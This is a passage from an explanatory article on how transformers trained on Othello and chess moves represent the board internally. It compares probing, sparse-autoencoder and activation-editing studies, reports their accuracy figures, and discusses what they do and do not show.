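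They did show that the internal board responds correctly to individual moves. In 1,000 cases, they compared two legal moves after the same history, one that flipped a chosen disc and one that didn't. The probe's "mine" score minus its "yours" score for that disc differed by about 14 between the two moves. That is very large, since a change of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7. All three hypotheses predict this result, because the latest move affects the board however the model computes it.

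Regular step lengths don't show that the model computes each state from the one before. Someone could set up a fresh board from the whole score sheet after every move, and successive boards would still differ by only one move's changes. Here, the layer limit rules out computing zₜ directly from zₜ₋₁, because no head up to layer 5 can read zₜ₋₁.

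## Does the answer change for chess?

The layer limit holds for any transformer that reads a game as a list of moves. Within that limit, the model has to work out whatever the list omits, which in chess depends on the notation. Standard notation gives the piece and its destination square, so Nf3 means a knight moves to f3 (pawns have no letter). Coordinate notation gives the starting and destination squares, so the same move is written g1f3.

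| Player | Standard | Coordinates | Piece | Square it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | e4 | e2e4 | pawn | e2 |
| Black | e5 | e7e5 | pawn | e7 |
| White | Nf3 | g1f3 | knight | g1 |
| Black | Nc6 | b8c6 | knight | b8 |
| White | Bb5 | f1b5 | bishop | f1 |
| Black | a6 | a7a6 | pawn | a7 |
| White | Bxc6 | b5c6 | bishop | b5 |

Standard notation gives the piece but not the square it left, and coordinates do the reverse.

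### Following a piece through coordinates

In coordinates, the last move in the table shows only that a piece moved from b5 to c6. The earlier move f1b5 shows that it came from f1, where White always starts with a bishop. The shape of a move also limits which pieces could have made it. A king, queen, bishop or pawn could capture from b5 to c6, but only a queen or bishop could go from f1 to b5. Knights are easier to identify, since no other piece can jump from g1 to f3.

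It takes much less work to find out whether a square is filled, and by whose piece. As with Othello's last-touch rule, only the latest event on the square counts. If a piece arrived, the square belongs to the player who moved it, and if a piece left, the square is empty. An Othello model has to work out many of these events itself, because the move list doesn't mention flips. Coordinates list nearly all of them. (Castling also moves a rook that the notation doesn't mention, and an en passant capture removes a pawn from a square that the move doesn't name.)

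Identifying the kind of piece could take one round of attention for each move the piece has made, which is too many for a queen that moves often. But a model could combine moves in advance. For example, "c6 came from b5" and "b5 came from f1" combine into "c6 came from f1", whatever piece stood on f1. Castling and en passant aside, a summary of fixed size can therefore describe any stretch of moves. It lists, for each of the 64 squares, where its contents stood before the stretch, or that the square is now empty. Swapped cups have a similarly compact summary, but Othello moves don't seem to. A chess model could therefore use the doubling method to cover a game of 150 moves in about nine layers. None of the studies below tests whether a trained model does this.

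In standard notation, Bxc6 identifies the piece on c6 but not the square it came from. The last mention of b5 is the bishop's arrival, so a model that relied on the latest mention of each square would leave a bishop there. To clear b5, the model has to infer that the bishop on c6 is the one from b5. That is easy here because bishops always stay on squares of the same colour and White started with only one on light squares.

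A rook's starting square can be harder to infer. Suppose White has rooks on a1 and f1 and plays Rd1. The notation would include an extra letter if both rooks could make this move. Without that letter, the rook may have come from f1 because a knight on b1 blocks the other one. The model then needs to know that b1 is occupied, which may depend on an earlier inference about which square a knight left. Othello flips are hard for the same reason, since working them out depends on earlier inferences about the board, but a chess move usually leaves only one square to infer, while an Othello move can flip many discs.

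### Asking a model where its pieces are

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer on games in which each move was written as two tokens, the start square and the end square. This let them test the model by stopping halfway through a move. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, they gave it f1 and checked which square it predicted next. The bishop on f1 can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. Predicting g1 would suggest that the model had misidentified the piece, and predicting g2 would suggest that it had lost track of the pawn there.

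In another version of the test, the researchers inserted piece letters into some of the training moves at random. They could then use the letter N to ask the model where a knight was. In the example, f3 and b1 would both be correct. The moves leading up to each test question contained no letters, so the model still had to track the pieces from coordinates alone.

The test used 1,000 boards from games that had lasted 51 to 100 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and it left out pawns.

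| Training games | Legal destination for the piece that moved next in the game | Legal destination for another piece | Correct location for a given letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 91.3% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 98.2% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 100.0% |

(The last column comes from the models that had seen piece letters in training.)

When the training set grew from 15,000 to 200,000 games, the number of answers in the first test that were impossible for the type of piece on the given square fell from 168 in 1,000 to one. The model had thus learned to track each piece's identity almost perfectly. Blocked paths and checks were harder to learn. Moves through a blocking piece fell from 48 to 10, and moves that left the king in check fell from 40 to 12. The remaining errors don't necessarily mean that the model had misplaced a piece, because it could have the whole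 board right and still miscalculate whether a path was clear.

### Limiting how far attention can reach

Toshniwal and colleagues also trained models whose attention heads could read only the latest 50 steps, or 25 moves. The test games were at least 51 moves long, so the heads could read at most about half of the moves directly. With this limit, the share of predicted destinations that were legal fell from 92.9% to 86.0% for models trained on 50,000 games, and from 97.7% to 95.8% for those trained on 200,000. The researchers conclude that the model relies on the whole history, even though the current board contains nearly everything it needs for a legal move.

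It may be more revealing that the limited model did so well. Its last step can't rebuild the board by reading all the moves itself. The 12 layers let information from the start of the game reach the end, but only if the steps in between pass it on. So a transformer can learn to relay what it needs through earlier steps. This could be a partial board or just a list of older moves. A model that can read the whole game may not use relays at all.

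(For 200,000 games, the paper lists identical scores for the limited model and for Performer, a different architecture, so one set may be a copying error. The scores for 50,000 games don't have this problem.)

For comparison, the researchers trained LSTMs, an older type of network that updates a single running state at every step and so has to carry the board forward. The LSTMs predicted legal destinations 73.8% of the time after training on 50,000 games and 93.4% after 200,000. Carrying the board forward can evidently work for chess, but the transformer needed fewer games to reach the same accuracy. The comparison isn't quite even, because the transformer had 85 million parameters and the LSTMs had at most 32 million.

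### Thirteen labels for each square

Karvonen's two chess models read standard notation one character at a time, using a vocabulary of 32 characters, so Bxc6 takes four steps. After training, the eight-layer model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer model 99.8%. They can't have memorised whole games, since in a sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

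A chess probe has to choose between 13 labels for each square, one for empty and one for each of the six kinds of piece on each side. Karvonen trained one set of probes for White's turns and another for Black's. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the probe doesn't have to combine a piece's owner with whose turn it is. Linear black/white probes failed in Othello because they had to combine the two.

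On 10,000 test games, the best probes labelled 99.1% of squares correctly in the eight-layer model and 99.6% in the 16-layer model. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the smaller model but didn't reach a comparable level until layer 12 in the larger one. Since the larger model took about twice as many layers, the game itself doesn't seem to determine how many layers are needed to compute the board. The larger model could apparently have computed the board earlier and left more layers for choosing a move, but it may use the extra layers to revise its board more gradually.

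Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, used coordinates instead. They trained a 12-layer model on 94 million games from Lichess, and its top choice was legal 99.9% of the time. Their linear probes also used 13 labels. (They number layers from 1, which the table translates.)

| Residual stream | Accuracy per square | Wrong squares per board |
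|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 78% | 14.1 |
| After layer 0 | 82% | 11.5 |
| After layer 1 | 85% | 9.6 |
| After layer 2 | 90% | 6.4 |
| After layer 3 | 92% | 5.1 |
| After layer 4 | 93% | 4.5 |
| After layers 5 to 7 | 95% | 3.2 |
| After layers 8 to 11 | 93% to 94% | 3.8 to 4.5 |

Before layer 0, the residual stream contains only the latest square and its position in the move list, so a probe can reach 78% accuracy without any board tracking. Accuracy then rises gradually, as it does in Othello, and in both games the rise fits both staged assembly and rebuilding.

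The peak of 95% is well below Karvonen's 99%, but the models, notations and boards all differ. Davis and colleagues trained their probes on the last steps of games, when it is harder to guess where the pieces are from their starting positions.

### Pieces that never moved

Karvonen's probes labelled about 75% of squares correctly even in networks with random weights. Many squares are easy to guess in chess because the middle of the board starts empty and some pieces stay on their starting squares for most of the game. A probe can label these squares correctly from a rough estimate of how far the game has progressed.

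Karvonen, Wright and colleagues dealt with this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) by leaving out pieces on their starting squares. They trained sparse autoencoders on the eight-layer chess model and on Li, Hopkins and colleagues' Othello model. From each autoencoder, they selected features that, when active, correctly indicated a particular piece on a particular square at least 95% of the time. They marked a piece as present if any of its features was active, then compared the resulting board with the real one.

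| Method | Chess, F1 | Othello, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, random network | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Sparse autoencoder, trained network | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.99 |

When pieces still on their starting squares were left out, an autoencoder's score after the first layer of the chess model fell from 0.52 to 0.01. Almost everything it had appeared to reveal about the board came from how far the game had progressed. After the sixth layer, leaving out both these pieces and the empty squares lowered the linear probe's score only from 0.99 to 0.98, so by that depth the model tracks pieces that have moved.

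The control also makes the baseline more informative. A linear probe on a random network scores only 0.26 when unmoved pieces don't count. Davis and colleagues didn't leave out starting squares, so their scores don't show how much of the improvement in the first few layers comes from pieces that have moved.

### Removing a piece from the internal board

To test whether his models use this board, Karvonen found the piece a model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square. He then sampled five moves from the edited model and checked whether they were legal on the board without that piece. Davis and colleagues made similar edits but measured how much probability the model gave to legal choices for the next square.

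| Model | Legal without the piece, before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen, eight layers | 41.0% | 90.4% |
| Karvonen, 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% |
| Davis and colleagues | 41.0% | 88.8% |

The scores before the edit are well above zero because the models also predict moves with other pieces. Karvonen edited several layers in each model. He raised the share of legal moves to about 98% by searching for the best edit strength for each board, so some of the remaining failures came from using one strength for every board. The edits also had side effects, such as making the model's representation of other pawns less distinct.

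Davis and colleagues found that an edit's effect depends on the direction of the added vector. In nearly 500,000 trials, adding the probe's direction changed the model's top choice 99.95% of the time, while adding a random vector of the same length changed it only 1.25% of the time.

The researchers also moved several pieces at once on the model's internal board. After e2e4 d7d5, the model gave a 75.8% probability to capturing the pawn on d5. They then edited the internal board to match the position after e2e4 e7e5, where White's pawn on e4 can't move, and the model gave a 76% probability to moving the pawn on d2.

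But a random vector is a fairly easy control to beat. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a study of a chess transformer with 270 million parameters, used a stricter one. It looked at pins, where a piece can't move without exposing its king. Edits along a probe's direction for pins changed the model's evaluation of positions. However, two controls, one of them a placebo direction for a broader concept, weakened the case that this effect was specific to pins.

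As in Othello, the choice of layer matters. Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the eight-layer model:

| Layer edited | Legal moves | Difference from no edit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 1 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 2 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 3 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 4 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 5 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 6 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 7 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Without an edit, the figure is 41.0%, and an edit in the last layer barely changes it, presumably because the model has already computed its move by then. Edits in layers 0 and 1 give worse results than no edit, so they must disrupt more than the one piece. Editing layer 4 alone works nearly as well as editing several layers together.

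The length of the game matters too. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that the strength of an edit should fall exponentially as the input gets longer, or the model's moves stop making sense. If the earlier steps of a long game help to restore the real board, an edit might still need to be stronger to work in longer games. The finding doesn't rule this out, because the strength at which an edit starts to do damage isn't necessarily the strength it needs to work.

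Davis and colleagues edit the step where the model makes its prediction, and Karvonen doesn't specify which steps he edits. Like the Othello edits, these experiments therefore show that the model uses its board, but not where the board came from.

### Which earlier steps the heads read

In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar examined how information moves through Toshniwal and colleagues' model. They ran it on the first 20 steps of 1,000 games and averaged the attention weights of each of its 144 heads. Twenty heads followed one player's moves, much like the mine-heads and yours-heads in Othello. Another seven attended either to the squares that pieces left or to the squares they reached. Most of the regular patterns were in the first seven layers.

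Chess models also seem to sort earlier steps by player, but attention weights don't show what the heads copy from those steps. Averaging also hides the heads that would be most useful for following a piece. In the example game, the bishop reaches b5 at step 10 and leaves it at step 13. A head that identifies the piece would have to attend from the second mention of b5 to the first, three steps earlier. In another game the distance might be 30 steps, so averaging over many games would blur the pattern. The first 20 steps also cover only ten moves, so few pieces have moved more than once.

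Davis and Sukthankar also applied the model's final output map after each layer. By layer 8, the typical result was already close to the final output, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. In one example, the square the model eventually chose for a bishop on c1 already stood out after layer 1. Reasonable moves can therefore appear before the model has finished computing the board, as they do late in an Othello game. The researchers set aside the question of how the model represents the board, so they don't connect the heads to particular pieces.

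### Different games, same chess position

Davis and colleagues tested whether their model represents a position the same way regardless of how the players reached it. They selected positions that at least ten of 200,000 move sequences shared, and measured how much more similar the residual streams were for sequences that reached the same position than for random pairs. The difference in average cosine similarity grew from 0.04 before layer 0 to 0.58 after layer 7 and 0.70 after layer 11. They conclude that the model's state doesn't depend on how the players reached the position.

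This comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Two games that reach the same position usually share most of their moves, while two random games may share few, so activations could be more similar for the same-position games because their move histories are. A fairer baseline would pair games with nearly identical moves but different positions. The similarity also keeps growing after layer 7, although the probes are no more accurate there, so some of it may reflect similar next-move predictions rather than similar boards.

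A good chess model shouldn't treat two games as identical just because they reach the same arrangement of pieces. The arrangement doesn't show whether a king has moved and returned, which would rule out castling, or whether a pawn has just advanced two squares, which could allow an en passant capture. Karvonen and colleagues found that a linear probe detects available en passant captures with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with zero in a random network.

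Estimating how good the players are would also help the model predict their moves. Karvonen's probes distinguished games by weak players from games by strong ones with 90.5% accuracy in the 16-layer model, and they were most accurate at its last layer. Two games that reach the same position through different moves may suggest different levels of skill.

### What carries over without a traced circuit

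None of these chess studies traces a circuit comparable to Othello's played and flipped circuits. They don't identify the attention heads that carry a bishop's identity from b5 to c6, or the neurons that compute from Bxc6 that b5 is now empty.

The transformer's design imposes the same limits in chess as in Othello. Toshniwal and colleagues' model has 12 layers and tracks pieces accurately after more than 50 moves, so it can't be updating a full board by one move per layer. The details of the Othello circuits are much less likely to carry over. Even the simple sum that marks squares as filled in Othello fails in chess, because pieces leave squares and others take their place, so a chess model has to take the order of moves into account from the start.

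However, coordinates would allow a cleaner test of whether a model carries its board forward. A researcher could run the example game in coordinates and, at steps 10 to 12, change the bishop on b5 to a queen in the model's internal board, before the piece moves to c6. After Black plays h7h6, the researcher would give the model c6 as the start of White's next move. From c6, a queen can move to c5 or d6, but a bishop can't.

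If the model started predicting those squares, that would mean it had taken the piece's identity from the edited steps. The edit would make no difference if the model had instead worked out the piece again from f1b5 and b5c6. The same test wouldn't work in standard notation, because the B in Bxc6 identifies the piece again.
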